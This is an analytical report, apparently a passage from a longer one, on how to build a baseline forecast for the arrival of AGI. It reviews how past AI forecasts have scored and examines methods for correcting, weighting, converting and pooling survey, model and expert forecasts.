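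The date of a forecast gives a first estimate of c. The ESPAI researchers answered in October 2023, before any of the models discussed here existed. The LEAP panel answered in April and May 2026 and could have known about Opus 4.6, but not about METR's study of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts have c close to 1 for that study, since it was their largest source. Dates are an imperfect guide, because a forecaster in 2023 may have already allowed for rapid progress.

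Recent progress should change a forecast to the extent that it differed from what the forecaster expected. In August 2025, METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Someone who had expected the historical pace should have moved towards earlier dates. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, such as a 50% horizon of 8 hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over 2 hours. For anyone who had put substantial weight on 8 hours, this was evidence for later dates.

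*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the opposite surprise. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, which was more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year. But the lower end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, which would have been almost no progress. A forecaster should therefore use a smaller L than the central estimate suggests.

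Forecasters can most easily count the same progress twice when they hear about it from several people. METR's study led the AI Futures Project and other prominent commentators to revise their forecasts. A forecaster who updates on the study and then treats the project's new forecast as separate evidence, with the same L of 3, would multiply the odds by 9, raising the probability from 20% to 69%. The project added its own calculations, which may deserve some weight, but most of the second factor of 3 comes from the study.

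Disappointing results need the same treatment. If Google's October report was 0.7 times as likely with AGI near as without it, adding it to the original update lowers the odds from 0.75 to 0.53 and the probability from 43% to 34%. This calculation assumes that the two companies' results are independent, given whether AGI is near. They probably aren't, since both companies train similar models and give them similar tasks, so the combined figure is approximate.

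## How earlier forecasts have turned out

If AI progress keeps surprising forecasters in the same direction, they could adjust their forecasts to account for it. They need a record of past forecasts and outcomes to judge how large the adjustment should be. Few forecasts of AGI itself have reached their target dates, so most of the forecasts scored so far concern smaller milestones, benchmark results and revenue.

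### Dates for human-level AI since 1950

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

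Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about predictions of when AI will arrive. They found little support for the theory that people expect AI just before they die, since only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespan they could estimate chose a date within five years of their expected death. They found more support for the theory that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away, since 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than non-experts. They had expected this because people learn to judge well from prompt feedback, and nobody gets any on AGI dates.

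The comparison of experts with non-experts came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a date. One of its eight entries, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry, and several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

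Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People who work on AGI give earlier dates than other AI researchers, as they do in surveys. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead remains, but it is weaker. It doesn't prove that recent predictions are wrong. Someone who said "20 years" in 1970 was badly mistaken, but someone who said it in 2012 meant 2032, which is still possible. AI Impacts similarly argues that if predictions differ by a century, many of them must be inaccurate, but the distribution as a whole could still be informative.

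The failed predictions are also a biased sample, because until AGI arrives, events can only refute forecasts that were too early. People who publish a date may be unusual as well. In a 1970s survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie, most respondents apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but the database seems to count that survey as a single prediction.

### The milestones in the 2016 survey

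The first round of ESPAI also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a bestseller. For each task, respondents estimated the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it was feasible, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it tried. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers six and a half years later, which gave labs a year to do any task that had become feasible by five and a half years. By Levermore's count, AI had publicly done 10 of the tasks, compared with about 9 implied by the forecasts.

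Levermore measured accuracy with the Brier score,

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Levermore also calculated what the researchers would have scored if all their waiting times had been longer or shorter:

| Change to every waiting time | Brier score |
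|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

Moving the predicted dates earlier or later made the forecasts worse. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also concluded that, on the broadest view, the researchers had got the pace of progress "just right".

A score of 0.21 is barely better than the 0.215 that someone would have scored by giving all 32 tasks the same 29% chance, roughly the average of the researchers' forecasts. The researchers were right about how much AI would achieve, but varying their forecasts from task to task hardly improved their score. They did have some idea of which tasks would come first, because reassigning their forecasts to the tasks at random would give a worse score, about 0.27 on average. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downwards, which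 probably makes the researchers look slightly worse than they were.

Deciding which tasks AI had done took judgement, and Levermore's 90% interval for the number done was 7 to 15. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, one reader argued that AI could already explain its own game play, citing among other evidence a chess game in which ChatGPT explained all its moves until it started making impossible ones.

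A check after five and a half years also can't show that a forecast of a distant date is much too late. In 2016 the median researcher gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, within 35 years, and of producing and proving theorems fit for top journals within 50. AI had done neither by 2023, so both forecasts improved the survey's score, though the theorem forecast would now be penalised heavily. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median forecast was ten years, a period that ended in 2026, so forecasters would learn a good deal more from scoring the survey again.

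Individual forecasters have scored about as well over shorter periods. Brundage (2018) reported a Brier score of 0.22 in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*. The forecasts did best where Brundage could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where they relied on a few bullish experts or a vague sense that a subfield was "hot".

### One-year forecasts for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median answers with the outcomes. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the researchers surveyed in ESPAI did.

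| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
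| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The second set of starting scores comes from o3, which OpenAI announced partway through the survey. People who answered before the announcement gave a median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 exceeded within weeks. Later answers brought the overall median close to the outcome, which makes the forecast look better than it was.

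Out-of-date starting figures caused some of the other misses. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The revenue baseline used an August figure for OpenAI, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents used a range of growth rates that topped out at tripling, which would have raised revenue from the correct baseline of $6.4 billion to $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

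Forecasters also underestimated the risk that AI would help people make biological or chemical weapons, giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI's risk rating in this area would rise to "high". Epoch AI counts that rise as having happened, although Binksmith and colleagues had expected the question to have no clear answer because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups' predictions were about equally accurate. These one-year results therefore give no reason to prefer either group's date for HLMI.

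Open Philanthropy's analysis of an earlier Metaculus forecasting tournament found a similar mixture of errors. Forecasters, who could win money for accuracy, underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by less. On AI questions more generally, Metaculus found that its users' forecasts beat naive baselines on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones.

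### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made predictions month by month, so it is possible to measure how far events have fallen behind or run ahead of them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculates a pace for each numerical prediction. A pace of 1 means that a quantity grew as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading AI company's valuation would rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, after about six months instead of two, so the pace was roughly a third.

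The overall pace in February 2026 was about 65%, and a note from July raised it to about 75%. These figures depend on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions into categories before averaging, which gave results from 58% to 66%. When they counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they considered this a worse guide.

The total also combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, up from a starting point of 72% but below the predicted 85%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

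Dividing the predicted wait by the pace gives a revised date. The scenario was published in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027, and has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during that year. At a pace of 65%, the 21-month wait becomes 32 months, and the transition runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it runs from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates than a constant 65% implied, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

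The August 2026 regrading, which put the pace at 70–90%, doesn't by itself show that AI had sped up, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. The dropped benchmark predictions included one of the worst misses. The largest error by then was about how much the public worried about AI. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hadn't happened.

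The authors graded their own work, though they published their calculations and identified the predictions that failed. Their scenario followed the path they thought most likely, but their median dates were later than the scenario's. A pace below 1 therefore means that AI moved more slowly than in one fast scenario, and it may still have moved faster than most forecasters expected.

### Forecasts made since early 2025

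Most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and Todd himself with what happened over the following 18 months. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
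|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
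| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders expected progress somewhat too soon. According to Todd, someone who expected the advances they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well. That rule is rougher than the other comparisons, since leaders seldom attach probabilities to their statements. One of their boldest predictions, Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, is close to its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

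Todd's own forecasts were too slow partly because they assumed a rate of progress between the trend before 2024 and the faster one that followed, and the faster one continued. Todd also misjudged how soon a low benchmark score could become a high one. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%.

The most striking LEAP result was on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. A reader pointed out that this score came from solving 5 of 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems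 in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The forecast was still much too low, but the small number of problems made the jump look bigger than it was.

FrontierMath results also need care, because a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Forecasts made in 2025 were for the earlier version of the test, and some forecasters may have expected flawed problems to hold scores down.

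Outside benchmarks, the largest error concerned new mathematics. In December 2024, ESPAI asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI's AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

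If researchers had assumed the same chance of success every year, their median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd gave such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. LEAP's experts were more confident about the long run. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives their median forecast as a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. They too were probably surprised to see it happen in 2026.

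### Should a baseline move earlier?

The simplest correction is to divide every waiting time in a baseline by some factor above one. This would have improved recent forecasts about mathematics and coding, but the factor needed varies widely. The wait for a Millennium Prize problem was about one seventeenth of what researchers expected, while Todd's wait for a nearly perfect FrontierMath score was about a fifth of the forecast. For the 2016 milestones, dividing by even 1.2 made the forecasts worse, and the waits in *AI 2027* should have been longer.

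Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI. Researchers build tests that AI fails now but might pass before long, and organisers of forecasting surveys choose tests on which scores are likely to change. A score of 2% can hardly fall, so most surprises will be upward. Companies then train their models to do well on the popular tests. Abilities that don't improve for years get fewer forecasts, so the record contains fewer cases of people expecting too much. The 2016 milestones did include some such cases. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than forecast in text and code, but more slowly in robotics and game playing.

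How to correct the baseline for past forecasting errors depends on how it defines AGI. Forecasts of AI capabilities have recently been too late, while forecasts of little effect on GDP and employment have held up. Forecasters also badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, but revenue measures what customers pay those companies, not how much the whole economy produces. The record supports somewhat earlier dates for a test based on non-physical work, such as LEAP's. It gives much less support for changing forecasts of transformative AI that depend on economic growth. The record is mixed on physical skills, which HLMI also requires.

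### Should accurate groups count for more?

Another correction gives more weight to whoever has been right. Bayes' rule supplies a formula:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the group gave to what happened.

Suppose two groups of forecasters start with equal weights and answer ten benchmark questions. On each question, one group gave a 20% chance to a result at least as high as the actual one, and the other gave 10%. If the questions are independent, the first group's weight becomes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the second's. But if the same general improvement in AI moved all ten scores, the ten questions count as one, and the ratio is only 2 to 1.

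Recent results are much closer to the second case. One generation of models raised the scores in mathematics, coding and computer use, and it probably drove much of the revenue as well. Progress was also fast in this period, which favours the most optimistic group, whereas optimists would have scored badly in the 1980s. Todd's ranking puts company leaders close to the truth, but giving them most of the weight on this evidence would mean assuming that the next few years will bring similar surprises.

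Other scorings don't show the same differences between groups. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. But *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 questions on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so the experts may still have been more accurate on AI.

The accuracy of people's benchmark forecasts may not measure what separates their AGI dates. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI decades later than Lifland, and a crucial part of their disagreement is about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. Two people who disagree in this way could make identical forecasts for every benchmark, and their scores wouldn't show whose AGI date was better.

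Forecasters also don't know how far skill at ordinary questions carries over to unusual ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises this problem for AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions such as who will win an election. The date of AGI is a far less traditional question, so a good record on elections might be weak evidence of skill at predicting it.

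### Should the curve be wider?

The third lesson Armstrong and Sotala drew from their data is that forecasters should be much less certain about any date. This advice follows from the spread of the predictions and the lack of feedback, so their misreading of the spreadsheet doesn't undermine it. Recent forecasts also support it, since the outcome fell outside the stated range in two of the five formal forecasts that Todd assessed.

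Widening a curve has quite different effects from moving it. Take the narrow curve from the beginning of the report, with a median of 2040 and σ = 0.5. One correction divides every wait by 1.5, and the other keeps the median but doubles σ to 1:

| By the end of | Original curve | Waits divided by 1.5 | Width doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| 2035 | 19% | 47% | 33% |
| 2040 | 50% | 79% | 50% |
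| 2050 | 86% | 97% | 71% |
| 2060 | 96% | Over 99% | 81% |

The wider curve gives twice the earlier curve's chance of AGI by 2030, and it also leaves a 19% chance that AGI will still not exist by 2060. This fits the record, in which published AGI dates have so far erred by being too early, while recent forecasts of capabilities have mostly erred by being too late. But a linear pool of people who disagree is already wide, so widening each person's curve before pooling may count the same uncertainty twice. Doubling σ is only an illustration, because no set of resolved AGI forecasts exists from which to estimate the right width.

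Of the three corrections, widening the curve has the best support. For tests of non-physical work, there is also a case for putting more of the extra probability on early dates. Large changes to the weights have the least support because the recent scores contain few independent results.

A forecaster who corrects for past errors can also count recent progress twice. If they have already raised the odds of AGI because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem 28 years ahead of the median forecast, they should leave that result out of the correction.

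## Combining the kinds of evidence into one baseline

Even after a forecaster corrects for past errors, the surveys, the base rate and the model of recent progress disagree by decades. To combine them into one baseline, the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each.

Holden Karnofsky combined the evidence by judgement in 2021. Drawing on several of the models, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI (TAI) at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI notes that the essay with these numbers is more about whether anyone can usefully forecast AI that far ahead than about modelling the date. No formula connects the sources to the numbers, so a reader who trusts one source less than Karnofsky did can't work out how much the numbers should change.

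### Epoch AI's weighted review

Epoch AI made its weights explicit in its 2023 literature review. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Separately, they weighted five judgement forecasts by how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question. Epoch AI averaged the staff's weights and pooled each set:

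| Forecast | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Growth phases | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Research insights | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| **Models, linear pool** | | **8%** | **27%** | **54%** |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 89% |
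| Metaculus, October 2022 | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 83% |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2022 | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 97% |
| Holden Karnofsky, 2021 | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 67% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 74% |
| **Judgements, geometric mean of odds** | | **25%** | **57%** | **88%** |

The whole brain emulation model forecasts when people could run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. This requires fast enough computers, a project that can pay for them, good enough brain scans and enough neuroscience to interpret the scans. The model simulates a date for each and takes the latest. It treats the four dates as independent, although faster scanning would probably speed up neuroscience too. Epoch AI's staff gave the model little weight because current AI has almost nothing to do with brain emulation and the model's projections of computing power had proved inaccurate.

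The weighted averages of the models' figures in the table are 6%, 29% and 51%, slightly different from the published 8%, 27% and 54%. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to the known points of each forecast and pooled the curves, which don't pass exactly through every point. The published 8% for 2030 is as high as the highest model's figure for that year, so it can't be a weighted average of the figures in that column.

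A fitted curve can also misrepresent a forecaster's views. Epoch AI fitted Karnofsky's curve to his probabilities for 2060 and 2100 and ignored the one for 2036. The curve gives a 24% chance by 2030, although Karnofsky had said only "more than 10%" by 2036. Epoch AI warns that the curve probably misses important parts of what he believed. His forecast has a weight of 0.12 in the pooled figure, so the error can't have moved that figure by more than two or three percentage points.

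Epoch AI published no single figure that combines the models with the judgements. It says the models help people form a prior, while the judgements are closer to a posterior, a view reached after considering everything. Averaging the two pooled figures for 2050 would give 42% but count the models twice, because several of the forecasters had already taken them into account.

### Testing the reason for two rules

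Epoch AI chose a linear pool for the models because each starts from different assumptions. The weight on a model can then stand for the probability that its assumptions are right:

P(TAI by y) = Σ P(Aᵢ) × P(TAI by y | Aᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the set of assumptions behind model i. For the judgements, which already reflect all that each forecaster knows, Epoch AI followed what it calls forecasting best practice and averaged the odds.

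The formula for the models holds only if exactly one set of assumptions is true, and these five sets don't exclude one another. Biological anchors and whole brain emulation could both be right about their own route to TAI, which would then arrive by whichever route was faster. Semi-informative priors fit even worse, because they deliberately leave out evidence about current AI. A weight of 0.28 on that model therefore acts like a 28% chance that such evidence is worthless. A forecaster could instead start with the model's 11% by 2050 as a prior and update it on that evidence. If the evidence were about seven times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2050 as in one where it doesn't, the 11% would rise to roughly the 47% that biological anchors give.

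Epoch AI's reason for averaging the judgements' odds is stronger, since these forecasters had mostly seen the same public evidence and interpreted it differently. Even so, the choice hardly affects the result. Applying both rules to the rounded figures gives:

| Pool | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, linear | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Models, geometric mean of odds | 6% | 24% | 51% |
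| Judgements, linear | 24% | 57% | 85% |
| Judgements, geometric mean of odds | 24% | 57% | 88% |

Epoch AI says its pooled models are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method. For these two rules and three dates, the weights matter much more than the method. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.14 and another gave them 0.83. The linear pool gives 16% by 2050 with the first person's weights alone and 41% with the second's. The pooling method may matter more for the median year, since three of the five models reach 50% only after 2100.

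Each staff member's own weights put the probability of AGI by 2050 between 54% and 59%. Their judgements mostly agree, so it makes little difference whose you trust.

### Comparing forecasts without pooling them

80,000 Hours reviews forecasts from five groups but doesn't pool them. For each group, it lists the definition of AGI, some strengths and weaknesses, and the year by which the group gives AGI a 25% chance. Those years are 2026 for the leaders of AI companies, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for published AI researchers, and 2047 for the superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament. The company and Metaculus figures date from January 2025.

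This layout lets readers see why a forecast might be wrong, which a pooled figure would hide. For example, the tournament's superforecasters answered before ChatGPT appeared, and their forecasts of growth in training compute have already proved wrong. But how far apart the forecasts look depends on the choice of 25%. Metaculus and the researchers are about five years apart at 25% but 16 years apart at 50% (2031 and 2047).

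The review still ends with an informal average. It puts "some weight on all the groups" and concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, though many expect it to take much longer. One reader could take "a realistic possibility" to mean 10% and another 40%, and without a stated probability, neither could use Bayes' rule to update the review's conclusion when new evidence appeared.

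80,000 Hours also argues that a decision may not need a precise figure. If 30% of experts said an aeroplane was going to explode and 70% said it wasn't, their disagreement wouldn't be a good reason to board it. This is a good argument for preparing for early AGI, but it doesn't help someone decide how much to spend, because that depends on how likely early AGI is.

### Choosing one definition

Pooled forecasts should all refer to the same event. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ten forecasts don't, and advises readers to take its results with "an extra pinch of salt". A forecaster can do better by choosing one target event and converting the other forecasts to it.

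The written test from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a good target for the baseline. It has numerical thresholds and leaves out physical work, which suits the usual meaning of AGI. The panel's forecasts are for the date when a majority agrees that a system has passed, but a baseline can use the test without requiring that agreement.

The safest way to convert a forecast is with an inequality. If every system that passes test B would also pass test A, then

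P(A by year y) ≥ P(B by year y).

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, so AI that achieved it would almost certainly pass LEAP's test. Researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gave HLMI a 25% chance by about 2032 and a 50% chance by 2047, which interpolates to roughly 38% by 2040. Their probability for LEAP's easier test should therefore be at least 38%. LEAP's experts gave about 22%, so applying the same definition to both groups widens their disagreement. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

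The inequality also shows a contradiction within ESPAI. According to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post, Katja Grace originally intended "task" broadly enough that a whole occupation could count as one complicated task. On that reading, HLMI implies full automation of labour (FAOL), so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, but respondents gave FAOL only about a 12% chance by 2040.

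Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives the FAOL answers little weight in its review of AI timelines. It suspects that the word "automation" made some respondents think of companies adopting the technology, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. If so, their dates are for a later event, and a baseline for capability should use 38%. Tom Adamczewski's analysis for AI Impacts instead treats both questions as measures of the same event, which would put the mean at about 25%. Neither reading is supported by direct evidence, such as interviews asking respondents what they had in mind.

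To go beyond inequalities, a forecaster needs to estimate how much sooner the easier test would be passed. One method is to stretch the curve. If the harder test takes k times as long, then

F_target(t) = F_source(kt),

where t is the number of years since the survey. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey, automating 99% of paid tasks was forecast to take twice as long as automating 90%, which suggests a k of 2. The chance of passing the easier test by 2040, 17 years after ESPAI's 2023 round, is then the survey's figure for 34 years, or 2057. For HLMI this is about 55%, and for FAOL about 23%, so the average rises from 25% to 39%.

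This conversion is rough. A k of 2 may be too high, because doing 90% of all paid tasks is easier than doing 90% of the tasks in every occupation, including the occupations that are hardest for AI. But LEAP's test also leaves out physical work, which would raise k.

### Admitting and weighting sources

Epoch AI included only forecasts that came with a detailed explanation and could easily be turned into probabilities, so it left out Daniel Kokotajlo's, which had less explanation. Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, which Todd ranks among the most accurate forecasts of recent progress. Requiring a detailed explanation excludes idle guesses but can evidently exclude useful forecasts too.

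Surveys of the public show why a baseline needs some requirement for the forecasts it includes. Convergence Analysis describes a 2023 survey in which the median answer from 1,099 Americans was that AGI would arrive in two years. In a British survey of 2,000 adults that year, the median answer was the 2030s. Respondents probably had very different ideas of what AGI meant, and few would have known much about the technology. Most statements by company leaders can't be included either, because they give no probability.

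Choosing how much weight to give each forecast is harder to justify than choosing which forecasts to include. Epoch AI's staff gave Samotsvety and Metaculus high weights partly because they knew these forecasters and trusted their ability. That is a sensible reason, but forecasters whose reasoning feels familiar to the staff may also share their mistakes. Staff who gave biological anchors a high weight also tended to do the same for Cotra's personal forecast, so a single opinion about Cotra's approach affected both pools.

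The 2022 persuasion tournament shows how much can depend on weights when well-informed groups disagree. These are the median probabilities of AGI that Convergence Analysis reports from its final round:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 10% | 48% | 90% |

Convergence Analysis suggests not worrying too much about which group to trust, because even the superforecasters thought AGI would probably arrive this century. That is reasonable for a 2100 baseline. For 2030, however, one group's probability is nine or ten times the other's, so the baseline depends mostly on how the groups are weighted.

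Forecasters can choose weights before calculating the pooled figure. Someone who sees the figure first can easily find reasons to adjust the weights until it looks right. Publishing each person's weights, as Epoch AI did, lets readers replace them with their own.

### Forecasts that share information

Most available forecasts draw on one another. Metaculus users can look up the ESPAI results, and LEAP panelists can look up Metaculus. Cotra's 2022 forecast came from the same framework as the biological anchors model, and Karnofsky's synthesis drew on several of the models in Epoch AI's table. Convergence Analysis warns that forecasts may resemble one another partly because of information cascades, in which people adopt earlier forecasts instead of adding their own evidence.

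Suppose n forecasts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 5/3, or about 1.7. With fifty forecasts it is still just under 2. Nobody can measure ρ for forecasts of AGI until AGI arrives, but the formula shows how little there is to gain from adding another group that reads the same papers.

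One of the main findings of Sarma and colleagues is that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. They write that the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal. The methods differ, but ChatGPT probably influenced all of them, including the compute-based models, because people choose their inputs. The shared shift is good evidence that something surprised the forecasters, but it would be stronger evidence of early AGI if the methods had reached it independently.

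A simple way to allow for copying is to weight related forecasts as a group instead of individually. Suppose three commentators adopt one model's 60%, and a fourth person works separately and says 20%. Counting people equally gives 50%, while counting lines of reasoning equally gives 40%. The adjustment changes the average only when the related forecasts differ from the rest. In Epoch AI's table, removing Cotra and Karnofsky raises the linear pool of judgements for 2050 only from 57% to 59%. Their overlap with the models has little effect on the average and mainly makes the agreement look more impressive.

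### Forecasts that have aged

An old forecast includes some probability that AGI would already have arrived. If it hasn't, the forecaster should remove that probability and rescale what is left:

P(T ≤ y | T > s) = (F(y) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)),

where s is the latest date by which AGI is known not to have arrived. In October 2022, Metaculus gave AGI a 10% chance by 2025, 29% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the later figures become

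- by 2030: (29% − 10%) / 90% = 21%
- by 2050: (63% − 10%) / 90% = 59%

The passage of time lowers the probability for a nearby date proportionally more than for a distant one. It also moves the median later, to the year when the old curve reaches 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 55%. The old curve reaches 50% in 2039 and 63% in 2050, so the new median is about 2043.

Comparing this aged forecast with a current one shows how much forecasters have learned. In February 2026 the Metaculus median was 2033, six years earlier than in October 2022 and ten years earlier than if nothing had changed except the passage of time. The aged forecast gives about a 29% chance of AGI by 2033, while Metaculus users gave 50%. That increase multiplies the odds by about 2.5, a rough measure of how strongly these forecasters took the new evidence to favour early AGI. Some of the change may reflect new people joining the site.

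Most of that learning seems to have happened in one year. Convergence Analysis records a Metaculus median of 2041 in February 2023 and 2031 in February 2024. The median has moved later since early 2025, when it was 2030 and the quartiles were 2026 and 2038. If 15–20% of the early-2025 probability lay before February 2026, removing it would move the median to 2032 or 2033 without any new evidence. The later date is therefore only weak evidence that forecasters found the progress of 2025 disappointing.

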